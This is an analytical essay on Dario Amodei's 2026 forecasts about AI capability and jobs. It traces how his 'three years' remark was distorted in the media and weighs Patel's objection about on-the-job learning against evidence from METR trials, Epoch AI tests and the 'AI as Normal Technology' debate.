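Patel asked whether an AI that could learn as people do would solve robotics at once, since a person can quickly learn to steer today's robots by remote control. Amodei replied that human-like learning was only one way to do it, and that models might also pick up the skill from training on video games, simulated robots or computer screens. He expected AI to improve both the design and control of robots. He estimated one to three years until the country of geniuses, one or two more for the revenue to follow, and an extra year or two for robotics, which together put large robotics revenue between 2029 and 2033. He didn't explain why the extra delay would be so short, given that robots,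 unlike software, have to be built one by one, possibly in factories that don't exist yet.

Amodei's remaining doubt about capability was whether models would master work whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel. Patel objected that people are good at both this and easily checked work, so a model that was good only at checkable tasks couldn't have learned very general skills. He added that such a model might not even automate software engineering, because engineers write about plans and goals as well as writing code. Amodei answered that skills were already carrying over to work that is harder to check and that models were already "pretty good at writing comments", though he agreed that software engineers also write design documents.

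Being easy to check may not be enough either. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The results were easy to measure, and the agents could test their ideas repeatedly, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. But the best ideas they came up with achieved only 15% of the improvement that the human researchers had found.

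### Silicon Valley and everywhere else

The economic effects depend on place as well as occupation. Amodei feared that growth could reach 50% a year around Silicon Valley. At that rate, the economy there would be more than seven times its original size after five years, while one growing at 2% would be about a tenth larger. He called such a gap "a pretty messed up world" and said he thought a lot about how to prevent it.

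A gap caused only by some people hearing about AI earlier than others would probably close fairly soon, but developing countries have a more lasting problem. In rich countries, Amodei trusted markets to spread the benefits, because regulators find it hard to stop something that makes a lot of money. Where markets don't work well, he feared that people would be left behind even after AI had found the cures they needed. He saw a smaller version of this risk in rural Mississippi. He said Anthropic was working with philanthropists and with groups that deliver medicine in sub-Saharan Africa, India and Latin America, because he didn't think the benefits would spread there on their own.

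Patel said that poor countries have usually caught up by combining their underused labor with capital and know-how from abroad, which stops working if AI makes labor plentiful everywhere. Amodei wanted growth to come from within these countries and suggested building data centers in Africa and starting AI-driven drug companies in the developing world. But a data center employs few people once it is running, and Amodei was sure that people would have a role in founding and supervising such companies only during the transition.

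## Where the "three years" came from

Amodei mentioned three years while he and Patel were discussing video editors. Patel employs several, and he chose their job as his example because he understands it well enough to judge claims about it. Over many months, his editors learn what his audience likes, what he likes, and which trade-offs to make. Patel asked when a model would be able to learn on the job what an editor knows after six months.

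Amodei didn't give a date at first. He said only that the country of geniuses would be able to do it, provided that it was good enough at using a computer. After about a quarter of an hour on coding and on-the-job learning, Patel asked more precisely in what year he would have no preference between a human editor who had worked for him for six months and an AI that had worked for him for just as long. Amodei guessed "one to two years, maybe one to three years", according to Patel's transcript. This was his even-odds hunch for the arrival of the country of geniuses, which he expected to solve many problems of this kind. When Patel repeated the answer, Amodei added that there were a lot of similar uses.

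This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do, but someone could easily mistake it for a forecast about jobs. An employer with no preference between a person and a machine will usually choose the cheaper one, and a business as small as Patel's could switch within days. For the economy as a whole, Amodei expected a further lag, probably of a year or two. He gave even odds only that AI would be able to do such jobs by early 2029, so the chance that most companies will have handed them over by then must be lower.

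### How it became a claim about jobs

No established news organization seems to have reported the interview as a forecast that jobs would change within three years. Fortune first covered Anthropic's cautious spending. Its 17 February article, by Quiroz-Gutierrez, covered the commercial pressure on the company, which had promised to put safety first.

The three-year claim circulated in less careful sources, though not all of them got it wrong. *Dario Amodei Says AGI Is 1-3 Years Away*, from the newsletter The VC Corner, applied the years to AGI, which is close to what Amodei meant. But *Dario Amodei* (snowan, 2026), a set of study notes dated 22 February, applied the one to three years to "specific domains like coding" and added a warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Amodei had been giving that warning since 2025, but it was not part of his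 answer about video editors.

By 17 March the two forecasts had apparently merged. The headline of gentic.news' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Predicts 50% of Entry-Level White-Collar Jobs* (2026) continues "Could Be Automated Within 3 Years". The article is labelled "AI-Generated", and its source for the prediction is a post on X by a user called @kimmonismus, which used the word "eradicated" instead of "automated". Amodei predicted neither in the exchange with Patel. According to the article, the post doesn't identify the interview, so the remark may not come from the Patel interview.

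If the "three years" came from the interview, the number 50 may have helped cause the confusion. Amodei gave Patel 50/50 odds over one to three years, and his older forecast was about 50% of entry-level jobs over one to five years. Anyone who half remembered both could easily produce the March headline. But people could make a similar mistake without the interview. The Gentle Light's *AI and jobs*, a summary of Amodei's January essay, gives "two to three years" under a headline about jobs, although that is when AI itself could become dominant.

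Tech.co's *Anthropic CEO* quotes Amodei's worry, expressed on the television program *60 Minutes* in late 2025, that the effect on jobs will be "faster than what we've seen with previous technology". The article is easy to mistake for coverage of the Patel interview because he described diffusion there in nearly the same words, but it contains no three-year forecast.

### Half of entry-level white-collar jobs

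Amodei's best-known forecast about jobs has a longer horizon. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, in fields such as technology, finance, law and consulting, in one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. In one scenario he thought very possible, cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year, "and 20% of people don't have jobs".

The unemployment figure is a separate claim, and its upper end is stronger than the claim about entry-level jobs. American unemployment was a little over 4% at the time. If half of all entry-level white-collar workers lost their jobs and none found another, they would have to make up about 12% of the workforce for unemployment to reach 10%, and about a third for it to reach 20%. Reaching 20% would therefore probably require heavy job losses among senior staff or outside offices too.

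Axios also described how Amodei and others feared it would happen. Almost overnight, business leaders would see how much they could save. They would stop creating new positions, then stop replacing people who left, and finally replace the people who remained. The first two steps require no layoffs, but they hurt newcomers most, because newcomers need an open position. The speed is hard to reconcile with what Amodei told Patel nine months later about large companies working through legal reviews and security checks.

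In the January 2026 essay, as Axios quotes it, he wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of these jobs over one to five years. "Disrupt" is weaker than "wipe out", but the change may not be a retreat, because "wipe out" was the Axios reporters' paraphrase of him. His "will" also sounds more certain than the "could" they used.

The weaker verb makes the forecast much harder to test. If AI eliminates half of the entry-level jobs at law firms, the firms' payrolls will show it. But a junior lawyer who used to read contracts and now checks an AI's reading of them has arguably had her job disrupted, even if she earns the same salary. By that standard, the forecast could come true without anyone losing work.

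Journalists often changed the wording back. The day after the essay appeared, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, described it as a prediction that half of the jobs "will be eliminated". Kahn did mention slow diffusion as the reason Amodei didn't expect a larger share. Another article that day, Fortune (2026), dropped "entry-level" and applied the prediction to half of all white-collar jobs, which covers far more people.

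The table sets the "three years" beside his other main forecasts.

| Date | Forecast | Horizon | Stated odds | Concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | AI writes 90% of lines of code | 3–6 months | None | Tasks |
| May 2025 | AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 1–5 years | None | Jobs |
| May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% | 1–5 years | None | Unemployment |
| January 2026 | AI "will disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 1–5 years | None | Jobs |
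| January 2026 | AI may be more capable than everyone | 1–2 years | None | Capability |
| February 2026 | AI does software engineering end to end | 1–2 years | High, but no figure | Tasks |
| February 2026 | Country of geniuses, which could also do the video editor's job | 1–3 years | About 50% | Capability |
| February 2026 | Country of geniuses | 10 years | 90%, later 95–99% | Capability |
| February 2026 | Demand for software engineers falls by 90% | None | None, but he thinks it will happen | Jobs |

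Amodei put numbers on his confidence only when talking about capability, so these statements don't show whether he thinks the loss of half of entry-level jobs is 30% or 80% likely.

The forecast also gets a little longer to come true each time he repeats it, unless people hold him to the first date. One to five years from May 2025 ends in May 2030, but one to five years from the January essay ends in January 2031. The March headline reduced this wide range to a single date. Three years from then would be March 2029, which is well inside either range, so the headline didn't contradict his forecast.

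### What he said afterwards

Amodei may have come closest to a three-year forecast about jobs in another interview that February, with Ross Douthat of the New York Times. By then the numbers had become so loose that Douthat offered him half of white-collar jobs or half of entry-level ones, over five years or two, "whatever time horizon you have". Amodei didn't choose between them. In the transcript, Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*, he gives customer service as an example of diffusion lagging behind capability. He thought AI could in theory already be much better than people at customer service, because it is more patient and more knowledgeable, but that replacing them takes time.

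Six months earlier, Amodei would have expected AI to disrupt data entry, legal document review and the work of first-year financial analysts first. He now thought it might disrupt software development faster, because developers adopt new tools so quickly.

Amodei told Douthat that software was already in its "centaur phase", a term from chess. By his estimate, for perhaps 15 or 20 years after a computer beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, a human checking a computer's moves could beat any human or computer playing alone, but then the human stopped adding anything. Amodei thought demand for software engineers might even rise during their own centaur phase, but that the phase "may be very brief". He said people had moved from farms to factories to offices over decades or centuries, while this change was happening over "low single digit numbers of years".

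Amodei gave a low single-digit number of years for how fast the disruption moves, so "about three years" is close to what he said. He was not describing when half the jobs would be gone, and he attached no share of jobs to that number.

Douthat objected that AI had been better than radiologists at reading scans for a while, yet hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Amodei replied that he didn't know the details of radiology, but that patients might not want a machine to diagnose their cancer. He expected the need for a human touch to vary a lot, and to be small in writing code or assessing a company's finances. A preference for people would protect some professions for longer than his account of diffusion implies, because it would remain after procurement was finished.

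After Amodei made more hopeful remarks about the Jevons paradox in May, Lichtenberg wrote that Amodei was changing the narrative. A month later, in the Bloomberg profile *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, Emily Chang asked him whether his forecast about half of entry-level jobs still stood. According to telecomlive's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, who keeps warning AI will wipe millions*, he said he didn't know exactly but described his view as "still the same order of concern". Chang asked whether the number was still 50% or had gone up, and he declined to give a new one.

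He went further in a policy essay published around the same time. According to a report on 11 June by IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, he wrote that AI could well cause large and lasting job losses even if people tried to limit the harm, and that this might be inherent in a technology that copies human thinking so broadly. He proposed retraining and wage support for a temporary shock. If demand for human labor fell permanently, he wanted governments to consider a universal basic income, funded for example by taxes on the companies involved or higher taxes on capital gains.

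In July, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quoted Anthropic's Peter McCrory as seeing no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so it is too early to call it wrong. Anthropic set out three levels of disruption for American jobs in September, and Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, put the period for that loss at four years. Losing one in five of all white-collar jobs would eliminate more jobs than losing half of the entry-level ones if entry-level jobs make up less than 40% of the total.

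The wording of the forecast kept changing through the fall. In early October, *Recent college graduates just had their worst September since 2014* (Mark, 2026) took a quotation from an X post saying that half of entry-level lawyers, consultants and finance professionals "will be completely wiped out". A month later, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026) correctly summarized the forecast as disruption to half of entry-level jobs in one to five years, but its headline dropped "entry-level". The latest version, in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) on 25 November, was that AI could replace "some" entry-level white-collar jobs in that time.

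### Warning or sales pitch

Many people suspect that the warnings are advertising. A company that could replace half of a bank's junior staff would have a very valuable product, and every warning reminds the bank of it. telecomlive's *Anthropic CEO* (2026) pointed to a "$900 billion reason" for Amodei's repeated forecasts. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). (Huang was rejecting a much larger claim than Amodei's, and he sells the chips that AI runs on, so he has his own reasons to want the public calm.)

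Amodei had already responded in May 2025 to the charge that AI companies hype their products, telling Axios that people who make it should ask themselves, "Well, what if they're right?" He acknowledged the contradiction in warning about a technology he was building, and said workers would be a little better off if the warning reached them. He also suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses a model, which he said was obviously not in his economic interest.

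Proposing a tax costs much less than paying one, and his question doesn't give anyone a reason to think the companies are right. Still, if both frightening and reassuring forecasts count as marketing, the accusation fits whatever Amodei says. IT之家 cites a Business Insider report that AI executives, including Amodei, had begun to talk more about shared benefits because their companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Kahn's view is more plausible. He thought the January essay worked partly as marketing, because Anthropic's reputation for safety attracts business customers, but he didn't think Amodei was insincere.

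## Patel's objection: the models are what is missing

Patel told Amodei that people blame diffusion whenever a model can't do something. Patel accepted that obstacles inside large companies cause "a slight slowdown", but he thought they were far too small to explain why firms still pay people to do almost everything. He concluded that the models must lack something people have.

### The comparison with a new employee

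Patel thinks an AI should be much easier to bring into a firm than a person. It can read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and copies of it can share what they know. Hiring a person is risky, partly because the people looking for work may be the ones other employers didn't want to keep. Once a firm has vetted one model, it can run as many copies as it likes. Yet firms hire people all the time, and workers worldwide earn more than $50 trillion a year.

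This is a good argument because hiring is slow too. A company that needs a year to approve a software contract will still advertise a job, interview ten candidates, and wait months for the new hire to become useful. It goes to that trouble because it expects to get a capable worker.

The $50 trillion figure makes the puzzle look bigger than it is, though, because much of it pays people who drive, nurse, cook or build, and no model in a data center can do that work. Companies also have personnel departments, employment contracts and a fair idea of what a bookkeeper with ten years' experience can do. They have much less experience judging an AI, which makes unfamiliar mistakes and which its vendor replaces every few months. Vetting one model doesn't remove the risk, because any flaw the firm misses will be in every copy. Copies could share what they learned about a firm, but Patel thinks they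 lack the ability to learn it.

None of this explains much about Patel's own business, which is tiny and keen on AI. He had spent years building tools for tasks that take in text and produce text, such as picking the best clips from a transcript. Models should be at their best on such tasks, but he rated their work at perhaps seven out of ten and still hired people. A person who starts at seven improves as Patel explains what he liked and disliked, and he had found no comparable way to improve a model. He told Amodei that this would stop him from handing a whole job to a model even if models mastered computer use.

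Patel suggested that the missing ability is on-the-job learning. Employers often say that a new hire wasn't much use for the first few months and then became invaluable. Patel doubted that AI would change the world very much without the ability to learn this way.

### Amodei's substitutes for experience

Amodei replied that slow diffusion is real even for a product that plainly works, such as Claude Code, which large enterprises adopt many months after startups do. This is good evidence of a delay of months, which Patel had mostly granted, but it doesn't explain why a podcaster with no legal department still needs a person to pick clips.

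Amodei thought broad training might make learning on the job less necessary. A model already knows more than he does about samurai, baseball and electronic filters, without having worked in any of these areas. If developers train models on enough kinds of task, the models may be better than people at everything from the first day.

Patel had raised a difficulty with this earlier in the interview. Paraphrasing the computer scientist Rich Sutton, he said that developers pay for practice environments to teach models to use Excel or a web browser, which something that learned as people do wouldn't need. Amodei said the environments were meant to get models to generalize, and compared them with the training of early language models. GPT-1 trained on a narrow set of texts, largely fan fiction as he remembered it, and did poorly on other material. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and could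 roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, although nobody had taught it to. He admitted that models need trillions of words, far more than people need, and called this a real puzzle that probably didn't matter.

He also thought a model could learn a good deal from its context window, the text it can consider at once. He compared this to what people learn at work, but thought it somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. If a million tokens equal one week of a person's learning, six months would need a window of about 26 million tokens.

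Patel pointed out that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and then stayed in roughly that range, and that people found models got worse on very long text. Amodei called this an engineering problem. Serving a long context takes a lot of memory on the chips, and quality can fall if a developer trains a model on short contexts and then offers long ones. But a longer window would only help with information someone has put into it. Patel's editors learn partly from his reactions, and he'd have to record those for a model to use them.

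Finally, Amodei saw "a good chance" that developers would solve continual learning within a year or two, and he expected trillions of dollars in revenue even without it. If he is right about the revenue, on-the-job learning matters less than Patel thinks. But a firm that can't hand a job to AI until models learn continually is waiting for a better model, so its delay fits Patel's explanation rather than Amodei's.

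### The codebase example

Amodei said that users of coding agents seldom complain about the model's inexperience at their company. Patel answered that programmers have a kind of external memory in the codebase, which most other jobs lack. Amodei took this as a concession because, in his view, a model that has read the code has done its on-the-job learning in the context window.

He is right about whatever is in the code. The disagreement is about how much is not in the code, and a trial by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, provides some evidence on that. Patel brought up the same trial in the interview, but he used it to ask whether AI made programmers faster at all.

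Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers paid the developers $150 an hour, gave them subscriptions and basic training, and recorded many of their screens.

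| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers were slower with AI but thought they had been faster. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and sometimes spent a long time on a suggestion before throwing it away. One wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI and then did the work himself.

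Patel correctly remembered that these were experienced developers working in familiar code, and that they had felt more productive. But he said their merged output had fallen by 20%. The researchers instead measured how long the developers took on tasks they had defined beforehand, because AI can raise output figures by making code longer or by splitting one change into several. If each task takes 19% longer, a developer finishes about 16% fewer tasks an hour.

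The trial supports Patel on the codebase too. Developers said AI lacked knowledge they had never written down. One said a particular line had to stay because of an odd case of compatibility with older versions, which the model couldn't have known. The projects also averaged 1.1 million lines of code. At ten tokens a line, that is 11 million tokens, far more than the million Amodei mentioned. A coding agent can search for the files it needs, but it has to know what to look for. But the researchers thought AI might speed people up a lot in small new projects or unfamiliar code, where the developer also lacks years of private knowledge.

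Slow adoption can't explain the result. The developers had the tool, the training and permission to use it, and they could ignore it whenever they liked. But 16 people are a small sample, and the models were a year old by the time Patel and Amodei discussed them.

### Later measurements

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools. In February 2026, eleven days after the interview came out, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data were unreliable. Many developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed the people who gained most from AI and understated the speed-up. The researchers had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which changed who applied. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, which made it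 hard to measure how long each task took.

The refusals suggest that the tools had improved, but they don't prove it. After the first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, even though AI had slowed the group down.

Other data suggest that faster programmers don't necessarily make faster teams. The company Faros AI tracks 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, its data still showed gains to individuals in May 2026, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster. Patel also asked why nobody could see a "renaissance of software" if coding had become so much easier, and this may be part of the answer.

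METR has since compared two models with each other, which avoids asking anyone to give up AI. In the pilot, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) estimates that Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That is a large gain from changing only the model. But a script's running time is easy to measure, and the task didn't require years of experience with a particular codebase.

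### Why no laboratory had pulled ahead

Amodei didn't dispute the first trial when Patel brought it up. He said the gains at Anthropic were "really unambiguous", because the company was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself and saw the results every few months when it launched a model. Patel replied that feeling productive was what one would expect from the trial. He also asked why, if coding models helped so much, the company with the best one didn't keep its lead. Instead, he saw Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind trading places every few months.

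Amodei replied that he estimated the speed-up at 15–20%, up from 5% six months earlier. This answers Patel's question well. Suppose one laboratory works 20% faster for a year and its rival works 5% faster. The first does 14.4 months of ordinary work and the second 12.6, a gap the rival could close in less than two months or hide with one well-timed release. Amodei added that Anthropic couldn't entirely stop competitors from using its models, which would make the gap even smaller. He expected the advantage to snowball.

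It is a weaker answer to the trial, because nobody outside Anthropic could check it. For a risk report that February, Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and thought the survey provided little evidence, partly because few people had answered it and people are bad at judging this sort of thing.

Better evidence arrived in the fall, after METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that METR's staff estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the reason, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. For late 2025, they thought other factors had probably mattered more than AI, which fits Amodei's low figure for that period. The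 estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 times if the data include other companies' models.

Anthropic was more cautious. In August it said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low. These figures aren't directly comparable with Amodei's 15–20%, which was a guess about all of the company's work, or with METR's measurements of how quickly the models were improving at tasks with clear answers. Still, AI was clearly helping Anthropic much more than it had in February.

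Even so, Anthropic hadn't pulled away. In October its Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the top than any Google model had been since February. Google was catching up even though it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration from AI in its own research that month, so a similar speed-up at every laboratory may not explain why nobody has gained a lead. Patel's question is therefore still fair. AI assistance may matter less to the race than computing power or the choice of what to work on.

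### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Patel's claim is easiest to check at an organization that wants to use AI and is free to do so. Epoch AI comes close because its work is studying AI. Its researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task. In October, Hong and colleagues published a larger attempt with six models and eleven tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had tools and could gather background information, as an employee would.

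The top-scoring models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. Their work is less useful than that score suggests, because somebody has to find and fix whatever is wrong with the other 35%. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them so little output that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

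Hong repeated the test in November with the newest models, and again none of the six met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The two were roughly level on Epoch's index, which therefore gives little indication of which would make the better colleague. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

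Lawyers and procurement didn't cause these failures, so Patel was right that the models lacked something, but it is less clear whether they lacked on-the-job learning. One task fits his diagnosis well. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean one. A model that learned from its context as well as Amodei hopes should have picked up the style. But failing to notice that an experiment had cut off a fifth of its answers was a mistake of judgment, since an experienced researcher wouldn't need six months at Epoch to catch it.

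In a contrasting case at Epoch, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so the researchers removed that task from the test. Epoch now partly automates the task in its daily work, apparently with little delay once the model was good enough.

### Patel changes his forecast

In November Patel moved much closer to Amodei on timing. Earlier in the year he would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best people, was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

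AI's progress in mathematics did the most to persuade him. In 2024 models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. In the fall of 2026 a model took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar reward. He accepted the philosopher Toby Ord's point that AI had shown very little ability to ask deep new questions, but noted that the model had solved the problem without it. He argued that AI research needs this ability even less, because researchers mostly want to know which recipe trains a better model, and they can find out by trying. Persistence and a wide knowledge of neighboring fields help a lot in such work.

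Patel still held his objection, however. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), released eleven days later, he said that today's models were still worse than people at almost everything, and that their poor ability to learn held back their productivity. GPT-6 could solve a Millennium Prize problem, he said, "but it can't be my video editor". He changed his mind about how soon AI researchers, helped by AI, would supply what was missing. He now thinks they could make as much progress in a single year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

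One of Patel's readers, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work in AI research is choosing a measure that captures what you want. Patel replied that good general measures exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. That would also be a reasonable test of learning on the job. But measuring an ability doesn't mean AI can work out how to produce it. The agents in Owen and Bye's experiment also had a clear measure, yet they fell far short of the human researchers.

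### Telling missing capability from slow adoption

Small firms that like AI are the best place to test Patel's objection, because they face few obstacles to adopting AI. If they keep hiring people for a task, the models probably can't do it well enough or cheaply enough. Patel's own firm is one example. According to an advertisement in his *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), his team uses an AI agent for one editing task, matching his notes to the right moments in a rough cut, but the editor who makes the cut is still a person.

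A vendor's upgrade to a model that large firms already use provides a different test, because the contract, security permissions and staff stay the same. If people suddenly give the model much more work, the old model was the obstacle. If the new model is much better and they carry on as before, the cause is more likely habit or the way the firm organizes its work.

Testing for on-the-job learning in particular requires comparing newcomers with experienced workers. A freelancer on a one-off project has little more than the client's instructions, so a model that lacked only on-the-job learning should be able to compete. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses real freelance projects of this kind. The best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard in late 2025, and the figure was still below 5% in mid-2026, according to HCAMag's *Your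 AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. Newer models may do much better. But the models of that time were failing at work that didn't require months of experience with the client, so they lacked something more basic than the on-the-job learning Patel points to.

A high score wouldn't prove Amodei right either. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, published the same day as the interview, that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and largely self-contained. So a model could complete every freelance project and still be no better at working on Patel's podcast after six months than on the first day.

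## Adoption over decades, or almost no delay

By November 2026 Amodei and Patel both expected AI to match the best human experts by about 2030 or sooner. People who accept that forecast still disagree about how quickly AI would then spread through ordinary firms. Some think firms would need decades to make good use of it, as they did with electricity. Others think the spread of a sufficiently capable AI wouldn't depend on firms adapting first.

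### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which they also call normal, and predict very large economic effects that arrive "on the timescale of decades". So they differ from the people Amodei complained about, who bring up diffusion to show that AI doesn't matter.

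The two divide the path from invention to everyday use into stages. Narayanan gives an example of each in a slide presentation that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. The last column of the table adds the most likely cause of delay.

| Stage | Narayanan's example | What takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Research and training |
| Products | An AI code editor | Finding out what users need and making it reliable |
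| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Learning what the tool is good for |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Changing jobs, firms and laws |

Amodei and Patel talk mostly about models and customers, and leave out the second stage. That stage probably explains much of why large companies bought Claude Code so much faster than plain access to Anthropic's models, since the models behind both were similar. Patel's difficulty with picking clips could also be partly due to a missing product, if the same model would do better work with a good tool for recording an employer's reactions.

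Safety is the first reason Narayanan and Kapoor expect delay. One of their examples is a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already suspected. Nobody could have learned this from the test score. After a few such failures, hospitals have good reason to adopt new tools slowly.

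Field trials also slow the development of the technology itself. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, compares Waymo's driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Waymo tests each stage of its work on real roads, and when the commentary came out, after about twenty years of development, its cars still didn't drive on freeways or in snow.

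This argument is much stronger for hospitals and roads than for most offices, where someone can throw away a bad sales presentation written by a model. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's plan to analyze "highly consequential tasks separately from less consequential tasks". Most of the work Amodei expected to change first is less consequential. For that work, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that adoption will take decades depends on the other cause of delay, how slowly organizations change.

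### Why electricity took forty years

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors did little to raise measured productivity in American factories for nearly forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor take this history from the economic historian Paul David. By his figures, motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories in 1899 and only a little over half by the early 1920s.

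In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shaft, which saved some coal. The large gains came when engineers gave every machine its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. To do this, they had to redesign the buildings and hire and train workers differently.

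An office can make the same mistake as the owners who kept the shaft. If AI drafts a report in ten minutes instead of two days, and three managers then take a week each to approve it, the report arrives after three weeks instead of three weeks and two days. However good the model is, the firm still has to decide whether it needs all three approvals.

The comparison with factory electrification has limits. Few owners wanted to tear down a working steam factory, so electrification had to wait for old buildings to wear out, whereas AI runs on computers that offices already have. Motors and power supply also improved greatly over those forty years, so some of the delay came from the technology not yet being good enough. Unlike a motor, which couldn't redesign the factory around it, a model can rewrite the old software that makes it hard to adopt. These differences suggest that AI will need less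 than forty years, but businesses still have to reorganize.

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* as a claim about the long chain of causes between better AI and its effects on society. They think the chain would remain long even if AI began to improve itself. In a section heading that daily.dev lists for the guide, they warn people who came round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they may have misunderstood it. It follows that the mathematical proofs of 2026 don't count against their view, and that only fast adoption would.

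One critic of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay largely agrees with them about speed. In *AI is not normal technology*, the critic accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI comparable to earlier technologies. In another version of the piece, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labor market will be unrecognizable in 2035. The critic objects to calling AI "normal" when it could change what it means to be human.

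### The J-curve and the 1.8 points

Reorganizing costs money before it earns any. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the result a productivity J-curve because measured productivity dips and then climbs above where it started, in the shape of a J.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce $10 million of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop their usual work to sort the firm's files and rewrite its procedures so that AI can use them, and output falls to $9 million a year. From the third year, all 100 are back at their usual work and produce $11 million a year, 10% more than before. The firm is $2 million behind after two years and breaks even at the end of the fourth. Official statistics count the ten employees' hours but mostly leave out the value of the sorted files and new procedures, so productivity appears to be 10% lower during the first two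 years.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, discussed this with Jason Furman, formerly Barack Obama's chief economist, at the Harvard Kennedy School on 24 September 2026. 赵, in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来*, reported on the event in Chinese and included a translated transcript. Furman recalled that a few years earlier, experts at an AI company had shown him how good models would be by 2026 and told him that many jobs would be gone by then. He asked McCrory why they had been right about the models but wrong about the jobs.

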